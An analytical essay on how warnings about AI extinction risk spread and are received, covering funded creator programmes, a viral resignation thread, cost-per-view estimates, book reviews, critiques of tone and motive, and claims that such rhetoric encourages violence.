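| Frame Fellowship | Eight weeks of support for experienced creators | Devote 60% of their content in that time to AI's effects on society | The Philadelphia Inquirer |
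| Plz Don't Kill Us | A month's free housing in Berkeley, partly funded by MIRI | Post one video a day, at least 15 seconds long, on any subject | Transformer |

At the event that closed the Frame Fellowship, Jeffrey Ladish, a former Anthropic security engineer who now runs a research group, told creators to drop technical terms because "No one will understand you." This agrees with the research on jargon. Ladish practises on strangers in bars and airports, telling them "I think we might all die", and finds that they want to hear more. But they are talking to a friendly man who can answer their questions, so their interest may not predict how people react to a video they can swipe past. Spartz also spoke to the creators and recommended stories, which he said evoke "the most primal caveman emotion".

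The organisers of Plz Don't Kill Us, a bootcamp for nearly 60 creators in July 2026, told participants that they didn't have to mention AI at all. They banned only videos that were needlessly cruel or "neglectfully misinformed". They expected viewers to trust creators who stayed themselves, and hoped that some participants would later choose to bring up AI. One participant with more than 1.3 million followers, who had mostly posted about hair, makeup and fashion, made a video about the Hugging Face break-in.

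The fellows' freedom had unwritten limits. Ronny Fernandez, one of the organisers, said he would encourage a fellow to argue against taking extinction risk seriously, but Transformer's reporter watched hundreds of the videos and never saw one that did. The fellows may have found the arguments convincing, or people who doubted them may not have applied to a programme with that name. Fernandez also raised the possibility that fellows who think the organisers are cool have a reason to agree with them. He and his co-organiser chose the fellows, and the application form included a deliberately crude question to put off anyone who didn't share their humour, even though the fellows' job was to reach strangers.

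Viewers may not know about this support. The Philadelphia Inquirer calls the SciShow episode a paid post, but neither it nor Transformer reports whether the fellows' own videos named the organisations behind the programmes. The need for a label is clearer when a group pays for a video on its subject than when a fellow receives a room and chooses her own topics. Still, a viewer who hears her warn about extinction might want to know who paid for the room.

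Critics regard the programmes as astroturfing, meaning a paid campaign that poses as a popular movement. The investor Marc Andreessen called the movement "a Berkeley lifestyle grift fueled by unaccountable dark money", shortly after his own firm had run an eight-week course for content creators. David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for consumers' poor opinion of the technology. When Transformer asked about the charge, most fellows were unbothered, and one conceded that the programme fits the technical definition. Paid speakers can be sincere, but the payments make the number of videos a poor guide to how many people came to the warning independently. Green is unusual in that he took ControlAI's money for the episode but also said that he leans toward thinking it "silly" that AI would kill us.

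Merve Hickok, who heads a non-profit that works on fairness and accountability in AI, objects to the money on both sides. She says it has polarised the field and drawn policymakers' attention away from AI's effects on civil rights.

The AI industry's allies use the same methods. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It's Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* describes a campaign by Build American AI, a sister organisation of an industry-funded political committee, in which marketing agencies offered influencers $5,000 for each TikTok video that presented Chinese AI as a threat. Two investigators also linked the organisation to an X account called "John Doomer", which posed as an opponent of AI and posted violent imagery, including an assault rifle. If they are right, some of the most extreme extinction messages on X came from people trying to discredit such messages, and studies of public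 reactions to "doomer" posts need to account for fake ones.

The bootcamp's audience figures give little sign that it spread the warning widely. Most fellows never had a viral video. The most viewed video on the programme's feed was a joke about a friend who has texted her ex-boyfriend. Another fellow got more than six million views for correcting false claims about how much water data centres use, which if anything makes AI look better. CJ the X, a video essayist who is an adviser to the fellows, doubts that such a programme can reach people who don't already agree with its founders unless it offers a moral argument, such as one about the power of billionaires.

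### How Jacob Coxon's resignation post spread

Coxon's resignation thread of 8 September 2026 reached a far larger audience than any creator programme has reported. He was almost unknown at the time and had been active on X only since January. According to *Jetzt kennt jeder Jacob Coxon*, an article in the Austrian newspaper Kleine Zeitung, he told CNN that he had drafted the thread in advance, revised it several times with a friend and hoped it would go "a bit viral". He also asked about ten people to share it.

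The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive that quoted Coxon 18 minutes before the thread appeared on X, according to paddo's *I Agree With Jacob* (2026), a post on a personal blog. Within ten minutes of the thread, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and well-known critic of the company, had shared it with his 50,000 followers. Kleine Zeitung puts the total at more than 90 million views within 24 hours.

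By 9 September the investor Bill Ackman and the politician Andrew Yang had responded on X, according to the Turkish magazine Ekonomist's *Yapay zeka devinden istifa etti, uyardı*. Coxon gave television interviews, and the singer Sheryl Crow urged her Instagram followers to take him seriously (Garfinkle, 2026, *The AI apocalypse warning that finally went mainstream*). Within about two days the Republican senator Ted Cruz had called the risk "scary as hell" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). The view count had reached 169 million by 13 September, and RedState's *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026) put it at just over 170 million on 25 September. More than half the views came on the first day and hardly any after the first week.

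Earlier posts on similar subjects reached far fewer people. Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning* gives the figures for an article in which Matt Shumer, the head of an AI company, warned that AI would soon replace most office workers. The table also includes an insulting post from the Democratic Party's account for comparison.

| Post on X | Date | Views | Likes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
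| Jan Leike resigns from OpenAI over neglect of safety | May 2024 | 6.1 million | not given | Lichtenberg |
| Mrinank Sharma resigns from Anthropic, saying "the world is in peril" | February 2026 | about 1 million | not given | Lichtenberg |
| Matt Shumer on AI and jobs | February 2026 | 33 million | 53,000 | Mediaite |
| Five-word insult to the Trump adviser Stephen Miller | 2026 | over 59 million | not given | Mangubat |
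| Coxon resigns from Anthropic | September 2026 | 169 million | 790,000 | paddo |

Coxon's 169 million views are for the first of seven posts. In it he announced that he had resigned and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", but he did not mention extinction. The sentence about AI killing everyone came in the third post. Many people will have read on or seen that sentence in the news, but we can't tell how many from the view count. The count also isn't a number of people, since someone who scrolls past a post three times can add three views. Kleine Zeitung was therefore wrong to state that 171 million people read the message.

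Details changed as the story spread. Coxon had written about what AI developers believe could happen by the end of the decade. NDTV's headline *'AI Could Kill Us All By Decade-End'* didn't attribute the belief to developers, and Ekonomist changed the deadline to "within 10 years", which moves it from about 2030 to 2036. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* attributes the quotation "AI could kill all humans" to Coxon, but the words come from Evan Hubinger's reply to him. NDTV also said Coxon had spent three years at Anthropic. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, only four months of it at Anthropic, as Mint reports. None of these changes is large, but the last one made him look like a more experienced Anthropic insider than he was and let his critics fault him for an error he hadn't made.

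### Why this post and not the others

Leike had made a similar complaint in 2024 and was far better known, so the content of Coxon's warning can't fully explain its reach. paddo credits the replies, in which Hubinger and two other Anthropic researchers publicly backed Coxon and turned one man's claim into something closer to an admission by the company's staff. Garfinkle credits the timing, since the Hugging Face break-in had given people a concrete example and many were already anxious about jobs and data centres. Both explanations are plausible, and one case can't show which matters more. The replies may also have been partly a result of the post's reach, because colleagues have more reason to comment on something everyone is already discussing.

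Some of Coxon's opponents think the campaign was organised. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community before he resigned, and that they quickly amplified his statements. In late September, Pirate Wires reported that a communications firm that represents Eliezer Yudkowsky and works with MIRI had tried to book an interview for Coxon on 9 September. That day, a Fox News presenter asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he answered "Not at all." He later told the Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before posting it.

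RedState argues that the later statement doesn't justify the earlier one, because the presenter's question wasn't limited to the time before the post. That criticism is reasonable if Pirate Wires is right about the firm, but it concerns Coxon's candour rather than the danger he described. Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the investigation did not show that he had made up his warnings.

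A publicist could not have produced most of the audience for Coxon's thread. Obsolete argues that no astroturfing campaign can get 100 million views in a day, because otherwise the AI industry would have bought itself a better image. This is persuasive about the size of the audience, but it doesn't rule out a coordinated start. A few well-connected accounts can give a post the early responses that lead ranking software to promote it, and public interest can then spread it much further. The thread probably had both an organised launch and a real audience.

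The argument over the launch still changed how some people received the warning. In *I'm real and these are my real beliefs* (2026), the law professor and blogger Ann Althouse looked for loopholes in Coxon's denial and regretted that the issue was turning into a fight between left and right, as climate change had. Several of her commenters discussed who was behind the post without discussing whether it was true.

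### What a minute of attention costs

The best-known estimates of what donors get for the money they spend on videos come from *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"* (Abramovitch and Chen, 2025). GiveWell compares charities by how much good they do per dollar. Abramovitch and Chen multiply a channel's views by the length of its videos and the share of each video that people watch, then divide the resulting minutes by the cost.

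Their estimate for Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years, goes as follows:

- Miles had received about $300,000 in grants over three years, or $100,000 a year. Over ten years, that makes about $1 million.
- A computer program collected the views and lengths of his videos. Assuming that people watch a third of each video, this comes to about 31.6 million minutes.
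- 31.6 million minutes ÷ $1 million = 31.6 minutes per dollar, or about three cents a minute.

Advertising on YouTube buys roughly eight minutes of viewing per dollar, by the same estimates. A Super Bowl advertisement buys about the same, not counting the cost of making it. Paying people the world's average income to watch would buy ten minutes per dollar. Miles is good value on these figures, but his costs and viewing minutes are both estimates.

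Abramovitch and Chen then adjust the minutes for the importance of the audience, how well the message comes across and how closely it matches what the donor wants to say. They gave Miles's audience a weight of 12. If the other two weights are 1, his 31.6 minutes per dollar become about 380 "quality-adjusted" minutes. With a weight of 4, which they gave the audience of the animated channel Rational Animations, they would become about 126. They chose the higher weight partly because all of the roughly 50 people they asked named Miles first, and three said they worked in AI safety because of him. As with the upvotes on Reddit, viewers whom the videos bored or annoyed were unlikely to be counted if the people asked were mostly in or near the field.

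The method can give very different results for the same work. One creator of short clips said his score should be 389, not 18, because Abramovitch and Chen had counted only about a tenth of his minutes and tripled his costs. Abramovitch replied that he had deliberately counted weeks of unpaid work as a cost, because creators don't work unpaid forever. In another case, a commenter calculated 228 minutes per dollar for a 27-minute film by treating its $20,000 prize as the entire cost, without knowing whether the prize had covered the filmmaker's expenses and time.

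Past averages are also a poor guide to how much viewing additional money will buy. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* proposed to train 20 people based on a figure of about 120 minutes of viewing per dollar, nearly four times the unadjusted figure for Miles. Established channels have already found an audience, but most creators fail to, as did most newcomers at the July bootcamp.

Even an exact count of minutes watched would not measure a video's effect on viewers. Percy, commenting on the estimates, points out that YouTube provides no data on whether people understood a video, changed their beliefs or acted on it, and suggests calling the measure "cost per view" instead of effectiveness. *Rethinking the impact of AI safety videos* also rejects minutes as the measure if the aim is to get people to act. One maker of longer videos avoids short clips because the people who make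 them can rarely get followers to buy a product, let alone join a protest.

Views and likes are poor measures of how convincing a post was. Shumer's article had 33 million views, but many of the people discussing it were mocking it. Coxon's post got about one like for every 214 views, while the bootcamp video about data centres and water got about one for every seven or eight. These rates are hard to compare because TikTok and X count views differently. People may also like a post because it is funny or brave, or because they already agree with it.

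Many people may watch a video while very few act on it. Suppose a campaigner spends $10,000 on a video that 100,000 people watch for three minutes each. That is 30 minutes of viewing per dollar, or about 3.3 cents per minute. If one viewer in a thousand then writes to a politician, each letter has cost $100. If only one viewer writes, that letter has cost $10,000, even though the cost per minute of viewing is the same.

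## What critics object to, and the replies

Published criticism explains why a warning annoyed someone, which views and likes don't reveal. Critics say that people who warn of extinction talk down to their audience, sound cheerful or unfeeling about mass death, advertise AI and encourage violence. Their articles are good evidence that some readers react in these ways, but a poor guide to how many do, because reviewers are a small and argumentative group and readers who are indifferent to a book seldom write about it.

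### Reviews of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

The book by Yudkowsky and Soares should be a good test of the charge that these warnings are condescending, because it explains a technical subject to a general audience, opens chapters with parables and claims near certainty about a question that divides experts. But few reviewers accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of talking down to readers.

Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk, *More Was Possible*, calls the book "marginally less condescending" than the authors' earlier writing, so her complaint is mainly about the earlier work. She also thinks the book suggests that most other AI safety researchers are idiots, but that is contempt for colleagues rather than readers. She says she can't guess how newcomers will take the book.

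One passage Collier quotes could also insult a newcomer. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence with strange goals would have no reason to fill the future with flourishing people. They remark that they could end the chapter there, but that people often find this "bitter pill" hard to swallow. Readers who believe they have noticed a gap in the argument may feel they are being called squeamish. Collier thinks Yudkowsky and Soares resent having to defend a point they consider obvious, though she grants that they then answer five objections, some of them well.

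The Hinternet's *Consciousness Still Matters* objects to another brusque remark. On whether a chess program "wants" to win, Yudkowsky and Soares write, "That's between you and your dictionary." The essay argues that whether an AI really wants anything affects what it will do, so the question deserves a serious answer. The essay is also rude about their book, which it traces to a "community of nerds" and their fever-dreams.

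Other reviewers dislike the prose. Transformer's reviewer finds it "unbearably smug and self-satisfied" and mostly cites examples of bad style, such as tortuous sentences and flourishes from fantasy novels. The reviewer thinks the parables usually make their point but keep reminding the reader that they are parables. Watkins (2025), in *The guru of the AI apocalypse*, jokes that Soares's contribution was to curb Yudkowsky's wordiness. The Spectator Australia's *The end is nigh* (2025) calls the book a blend of "third-rate sci-fi" and poor analysis. However, Transformer's reviewer concedes that even some critical reviews called the book extremely readable.

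The most hostile reviewers mainly say that the book is wrong. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book supports an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises instead of extraordinary evidence. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* reaches the same verdict.

Collier gives a more detailed version of this objection. She thinks the argument depends on a "fast takeoff", in which AI quickly goes from below human ability to far above it. If that happens, engineers get only one attempt at controlling a superintelligence, and studying today's weaker systems teaches them little. If AI improves gradually, they can learn from smaller failures. According to Collier, the book covers fast takeoff in two sentences of its introduction and never argues for it. Responding to an earlier version of her essay, Yudkowsky said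 his arguments don't depend on a fast takeoff, but she disagrees.

Complaints about how the warnings are delivered come largely from people who share the authors' worry. Collier says she takes the danger from superintelligence seriously, and Transformer's reviewer agrees that companies must at some point stop. *Review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes hoping for a clear explanation of why experts are so concerned and being disappointed. The LessWrong user who found an AI safety meme condescending was also an ally. Allies have more reason than opponents to want the warning improved, so their complaints may be a poor guide to how the same sentences strike someone who has never thought about the subject.

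An editor can quickly cut a patronising remark, but a missing argument for fast takeoff has to be written. A missing argument can also make a book seem patronising, because a reader who doubts the skipped step may conclude that the writer thinks it too obvious to explain, and feel stupid or insulted. A commenter on Transformer's review replied that nobody can cover everything in 233 pages and that the authors' website answers many of the objections. That is a fair defence of the argument, but a reader annoyed by the book is unlikely to visit the website.

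Reviewers also disagree about how to treat the authors' certainty. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity by 2010, but adds that a person can be overconfident and a serial doom-monger "and still be right", and that readers have every incentive to disbelieve the book. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* sets aside the authors' manner, arguing that all that matters about such a claim is whether it is correct.

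Euan Lawson, who edits the British Journal of General Practice, had a different difficulty. He did not reject the book's message, but he wrote that repeating it almost made him blush because it seems so melodramatic. People who find a warning plausible may still keep it to themselves if it embarrasses them, and then it won't spread by word of mouth.

### Soares's case for speaking bluntly

Soares thinks the embarrassment starts with the speakers. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (Soares, 2025), written before the book came out, he argues that listeners take social cues from the speaker. They will treat the belief that AI could kill everyone as shameful if the speaker seems ashamed of it, and are more likely to take it seriously if the speaker describes a serious and widely recognised danger.

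He describes a dinner where he had urged the other guests to speak their minds to an elected official. The boldest warning they gave was that AI might help Iranians work out how to make nuclear material. The official replied that superintelligence might wipe out humanity, and that the process could start within three years. In this account, the experts were hiding a fear that the official already shared.

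His main evidence is the praise that the book received before publication.

| Whom the authors approached | Response, according to Soares |
|---|---|
| Famous people, by unsolicited email | Few replied |
| People who work in AI | Most declined to comment |
| Elected officials | Most declined to comment, though some praised the book privately |
| Seven national security professionals | Five gave strong praise, one gave a qualified statement, one had no time |
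| Well-known people with a distant personal connection to the authors | Most gave a solid endorsement |

The security professionals are Soares's best example, because he reports the whole group and had expected less from them. But there were only seven of them. Even if only half of all such people would praise the book, there would be a more than one in five chance that at least five out of seven would. The response from people with a personal connection is harder to interpret, since Soares and Yudkowsky lost track of whom they had asked, and it is awkward to refuse a friend of a friend. Like the signatures on ControlAI's statement, the endorsements show that blunt speech can win respectable support, but not that it wins more support than cautious speech.

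Soares advised people drafting California's SB 1047 to be much more explicit about extinction, but they didn't follow his advice. The bill, which more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports, passed the legislature but was vetoed. A friend who helped write it concluded that it had been slightly too controversial, while Soares concluded that it had been too timid, because politicians took it for an ordinary attempt to regulate a new industry. He accepts that the outcome fits both views. His explanation does identify a real weakness in cautious messages, since someone who says that everyone may die and then asks for an annual report sounds as if he is hiding something.

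Commenters under Soares's essay saw a risk in acting as if the danger were obvious. One wrote that when a speaker treats a disputed statement as obvious, listeners wonder whether he takes them for idiots and no longer feel free to ask why he believes it. Soares replied that he didn't want anyone to pretend. By courage he means stating the real concern plainly, and he accepts that seeming arrogant can cause a backlash. He suggests telling a senator "you don't have to agree with me" before explaining the danger.

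Another commenter noticed that Soares's examples of good statements give the speaker's own view, such as "I don't think humanity should be doing it", while several of his bad examples press the listener to agree, such as "we can all agree". The research on reactance supports giving one's own view. But Soares also recommends asking a dismissive person what he thinks he knows that Nobel laureates and the heads of AI laboratories don't. That question puts heavy pressure on the listener and implies that he shouldn't judge for himself. He may also respond by naming an eminent sceptic, such as Yann LeCun.

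Soares particularly dislikes the argument that even a very small chance of extinction deserves attention because the loss would be so great. A commenter explained that people often hear such arguments about many dangers and have learned to ignore them. New Scientist's reviewer called the book's case a form of Pascal's wager, the argument that even a slight chance of an infinite reward makes it worth believing in God. That description fits the small-chance argument better than the book, whose authors think building superintelligence would probably cause extinction. A speaker who believes the danger is large therefore gains little by understating it, because doing so misstates his view and makes him easier to dismiss.

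### Too cheerful or too dry

A plain statement can still sound wrong if its tone doesn't suit its content. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, gives the example of Hubinger's reply to Coxon that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Wennerberg says Hubinger announced his estimate of the risk, more than 10%, like "a fun little factoid", much as one might mention that many Anthropic employees play the card game *Magic: The Gathering*.

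Wennerberg's second example is a long post by Buck Shlegeris, a safety researcher, about a new forecast of when superintelligence will arrive. Shlegeris put the chance of an AI disaster within a year at perhaps 20%, but in Wennerberg's opinion he obscured the danger with dry qualifiers. Wennerberg thinks most people who believed such numbers would be distraught. He finds the Stop AI protesters easier to relate to because nobody could doubt that they believe what they say. They have chained themselves to the gates of OpenAI's headquarters and carry posters reading "AI WILL KILL US ALL".

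Wennerberg assumes that the researchers are sincere but complains that they can't convince other people of it. He doesn't try to judge whether their warnings are true. He suspects that they have trained themselves not to feel fear and that they take an unacknowledged pleasure in imagining the apocalypse. The second suspicion is speculation about strangers' feelings. People are also less doubtful than he implies, at least about executives, since roughly half of Americans told Politico's pollsters that AI leaders who warn of human deaths mean it.

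Some of the qualifiers he finds dry are necessary. The 20% includes death and enslavement, but also a major war or the release of a biological weapon disrupting ordinary life. Without the qualifiers, readers would mistake the figure for a 20% chance of extinction within a year, which Shlegeris didn't claim. Shlegeris could still have put the number first and the details after it.

Calm speech doesn't usually suggest insincerity. A surgeon who tells a patient in a level voice that one in ten people die during an operation sounds competent. But Hubinger, unlike the surgeon, is among the people he says may die, and he works for one of the companies building the technology. Wennerberg finds it especially strange that someone can believe this and stay in the job, so a different tone might not help. Hubinger would have to explain why he thinks his work makes the outcome better.

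People inside the movement have made a similar criticism of executives. Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast about AI extinction, discussed Amodei's long January 2026 essay with Harlan Stewart, who works in communications for MIRI. The outline of the episode, *What Dario Amodei Misses In "The Adolescence of Technology"*, sums up their reaction as "the missing mood".

Critics also fault speakers who do show strong feeling. Wennerberg himself thinks the Stop AI activists seem "a little bit mad", and The Hinternet's essay compares Yudkowsky and Soares to people who work themselves up over ghosts.

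Jokes can also make people doubt that a warning is sincere. On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky announced that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity", because, he said, humanity wasn't going to solve how to control AI. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as "ostensibly" an April Fool's Day joke. Readers who knew Yudkowsky's views could tell that his despair was real, but others could dismiss the post as a joke because of its date.

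### Warnings as advertising

Critics who think the warnings help to sell AI disagree about whether the speakers intend this. OpenAI and Anthropic are both considering stock market listings that could value them at a trillion dollars. In *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, Serazio (2026), a professor of communication, argues that such companies need to be selling the most powerful technology in history. A warning that AI could end civilisation also suggests that it can handle routine work such as answering emails. In his view, Coxon's warning helps to sell AI, "intentional or not".

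Tenbarge's *I don't believe AI will kill us all* (2026) is harsher. She calls apocalyptic announcements a tried and tested way for the industry to create hype and influence regulation, and says they terrorise the public. After she shared a sceptical thread about Coxon, she was flooded with messages from anxious people and from people who couldn't see how an industry benefits from saying it is working toward human extinction. The messages are direct evidence that the warning frightened some people, though those who write to a journalist are probably more worried than most.

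Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026), in *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, call the warnings "the narrative of Big Tech". They argue that people who fear AI and people who promote it both believe that its development is inevitable and that it will become powerful and autonomous. This describes some executives well, but not Yudkowsky and Soares, who think governments can stop superintelligence and want to make it illegal to own more than eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Companies now train their leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so nobody trying to sell those models would ask for such a law.

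Other critics argue that the warnings serve companies' commercial interests. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, Andrew Ng (2025) writes that a few entrepreneurs have used the supposed dangers to interest investors, and that companies training large models have lobbied for heavy regulation of their competitors, including those that release models openly. The law professor Ryan Calo offered a version of the distraction hypothesis in Undark in 2023, arguing that discussing a hypothetical catastrophe costs a company less than repairing the harm its products already do. Calo still thought most signatories of the CAIS statement were sincere.

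People who gave up money or position to speak are the best evidence against the claim that nobody believes the warning. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak more freely. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* reports that he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Noahpinion's *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* lists five others who left AI companies over safety or warned about it after leaving, among them Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo. None of these people needs a former employer to be highly valued in order to be heard. Like anyone who speaks in public, though, they may still have something to gain, such as attention, a reputation or a job with a campaign group.

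An example with invented numbers shows why a listener might trust a researcher who resigns in protest more than an executive who issues a warning. Suppose she puts the chance of serious danger at 10% before hearing from either. She thinks an executive would probably issue a warning whether or not the danger was serious, because it also helps his company. She thinks a researcher would seldom resign in protest, but would be four times as likely to do so if the danger was serious.

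| | Executive who warns | Researcher who resigns and warns |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of this if the danger is serious | 90% | 20% |
| Chance of this if it isn't | 80% | 5% |
| Her estimate before | 10% | 10% |
| Her estimate after | 11% | 31% |

For the researcher, the last figure is (0.1 × 0.20) ÷ (0.1 × 0.20 + 0.9 × 0.05), or about 0.31. The executive's warning barely changes her mind, even if he is sincere, because she would have expected it from him anyway. This also explains why opponents tried so hard to find a publicist behind Coxon's post, since his warning is much weaker evidence if he had something to gain.

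The calculation gives the researcher too much credit because it assumes that she picked him before knowing what he would do. AI companies employ thousands of researchers, so a few might resign in protest even if the danger were small, and the public hears far more about those few than about the colleagues who stayed.

Resignations don't refute Serazio's argument, because a sincere warning can also be good advertising. Testing his argument would mean finding out whether the warnings bring in money. There are signs that they don't attract customers. Serazio studied more than seventy television commercials for AI and found themes such as entrepreneurial empowerment and efficiency. Companies could mention extinction in their commercials if it sold subscriptions. The British adults who told Opinium that the warnings had made them cut back on AI are further evidence. Investors may react differently,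 since they are buying a share of future power rather than help with everyday tasks. Nobody appears to have measured whether extinction warnings raise a company's value.

The history of executives' warnings partly supports the critics. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025), a magazine article, describes their early alarm as "perversely excellent marketing" that was also useful for lobbying. Later the same executives began saying Chinese AI was a greater threat than rogue AI, which is an argument for building faster. That change fits the view that they choose their warnings to suit their business, although they may have honestly come to fear China more. In September 2026 Amodei called for a slowdown, and the heads of other laboratories quickly agreed. A slowdown would hurt their companies in some ways, but it could also protect the leading firms from newcomers.

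Prospect suggests a third possibility, that people in the industry have told a story about brilliant men and their incomprehensible machines for so long that they now believe it. This would explain why people with no shares still issue warnings. The idea is hard to test because it fits both sincere and self-interested warnings.

Critics can have interests too. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025), which attacks the case for extinction risk, first appeared on the website of Mechanize, an AI company whose critics say its work will destroy the world. Its arguments may still be good, just as Hinton may be wrong, because a motive is a reason to check a claim but doesn't show that the claim is false.

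### Blame for violence

The most serious accusation is that extinction messages encourage people to attack those who build AI. In *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence*, Abrams (2026) argues that people who expect the end of the world tolerate more risk and become more willing to support or commit extreme acts. Ordinary moral rules may seem to no longer apply when everyone is about to die. She points to the Islamic State, which used an apocalyptic vision to justify brutality and create urgency, and to white supremacists who try to hasten the collapse of society. She blames company heads for this rhetoric as much as she blames campaigners.

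Abrams's main example from AI is an attack in April 2026, when a man threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's home in San Francisco and then tried to break into OpenAI's headquarters. According to Abrams, the suspect had told podcast reporters beforehand that AI would probably end the human race, and carried a manifesto with a list of AI executives to kill. She also mentions the Zizians, a group linked to six deaths, whose leader came to see AI as a threat to humanity. Abrams cites no verdict in either case, so her account of the suspect's motives remains an allegation.

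In Shapira's *Are AI Doomers “Calling for Violence” Against AI CEOs*, recorded within days of the attack, the investor Steven Balik accused Yudkowsky of calling for bombing. He was referring to Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in Time magazine, which argued that governments should be willing to destroy data centres that broke an international agreement. Shapira, who belongs to PauseAI, replied that this isn't a call for private violence. Campaigners can reasonably insist that a state enforcing a treaty is very different from a man with a petrol bomb. Transformer's reviewer makes a more practical criticism of the book, which contains a similar proposal. The reviewer argues that a threat of force stands behind all international agreements, so the book could have said that without dwelling on the bombing of data centres.

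The suspect had joined PauseAI's online chat and written about 30 messages there. Shapira said he didn't remember the exact words, but he recalled the suspect writing in some of them that there was not much anyone could do and that he might take matters into his own hands. Shapira said other members told the suspect clearly that this was not what they did. If Shapira remembers correctly, the suspect felt helpless as well as afraid, which is another reason to give frightened people something lawful and useful to do.

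One attack can't show that extinction warnings cause violence, because nobody knows what this man would have done if he had never heard of AI risk. The warnings may have given him a motive, or he may already have been inclined to violence and looked for a cause that seemed to justify it. Theodore Kaczynski, whom Abrams also mentions, sent bombs for nearly 20 years in the name of resistance to technology, long before anyone campaigned on AI extinction.

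Belief in an approaching catastrophe is also far too common to predict violence by itself. Abrams cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans thought they were living in the end times. That is roughly 100 million adults, and almost none of them attack anyone.

But the low rate doesn't make her concern unreasonable. If a warning reached 100 million people and drove one of them to murder, no experiment with 10,000 participants would detect it, and the death would still matter. Researchers could count threats against AI staff over several years and check whether they rise after prominent warnings and then fall. They could also randomly assign people to a sober or apocalyptic version of the same warning and ask how far they would justify violence, though hardly anyone who justifies violence in a survey goes on to commit it.

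Abrams says that companies must be open about the risks, but asks for language based on facts instead of fear. That advice is harder to follow for extinction than for most other risks. In *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, Singal introduces the claim that AI might kill everybody by saying "there's no non-alarmist way to say this". A speaker can still avoid casting anyone as a villain, explain how uncertain the forecast is, and condemn violence when giving the warning.

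### Pinker and Alexander

Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist, has criticised the warnings for years. Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023) quotes his argument that discussions of the subject are "unmoored" from science and every other source of knowledge "outside the theater of the imagination". He also mocked the people who hold these discussions, saying they share a bad habit of reasoning with a movement that had gone from preventing malaria to filling the galaxy with simulated minds.

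In September 2026 Scott Alexander, annoyed by Pinker's social media posts, challenged him to a public debate. Pinker declined in an open letter. According to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a summary of a report by The Decoder published by the Chinese technology site IT之家, he regarded such debates as a spectator sport. He admitted he had underestimated how capable language models would become and how recklessly companies would release them. He also found it ironic that many people driving the AI race came from the community that had warned about it.

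Alexander replied with a letter of his own. He reports that Pinker apologised for any unintended offence but denied making personal attacks. Alexander did not accept this and called Pinker's public writing on AI "dishonorable". He joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbids duels, and said he would enjoy reading Pinker's words back to him on stage and watching him squirm.

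Pinker thinks people who expect superintelligence treat intelligence as a single quantity that can keep growing, when any real mind is good at some problems and bad at others and must learn about the world by observation and experiment. Alexander replies that later versions of GPT have been better than earlier ones at nearly everything, and that Pinker has repeatedly expected such progress to stop. He also cites a 2017 spoof paper arguing that machines can never be larger than humans because size is not a single quantity, since a thing can be tall but thin. Alexander says a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, and an AI could be more intelligent than a person in the same way.

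Alexander's joke shows that a quantity can be imprecisely defined and still allow clear comparisons, but it also makes Pinker look silly. Readers who already agree with Alexander will probably enjoy both, while those who share Pinker's doubts may feel that Alexander is laughing at them too.

Each camp believes the other looks down on it. Alexander objects to Pinker's contempt for people who worry about extinction, and Collier objects to Yudkowsky's contempt for researchers who are less certain of it. Some sceptics openly use ridicule to oppose the idea of human-level AI, as Bender and colleagues do in podcast episodes they describe as "ridicule as praxis". This probably pleases listeners who already agree, but a frightened listener seeking reassurance may feel mocked too.

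Pinker and Alexander agree more about what to do than their letters suggest. Pinker takes bioterrorism, cyberattacks and unrestrained AI agents seriously, and wants careful safety engineering with independent oversight, accountability and human control. Alexander, who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, wants better safety research and an international agreement to slow AI down. Both think a live debate is a poor way to find out who is right.
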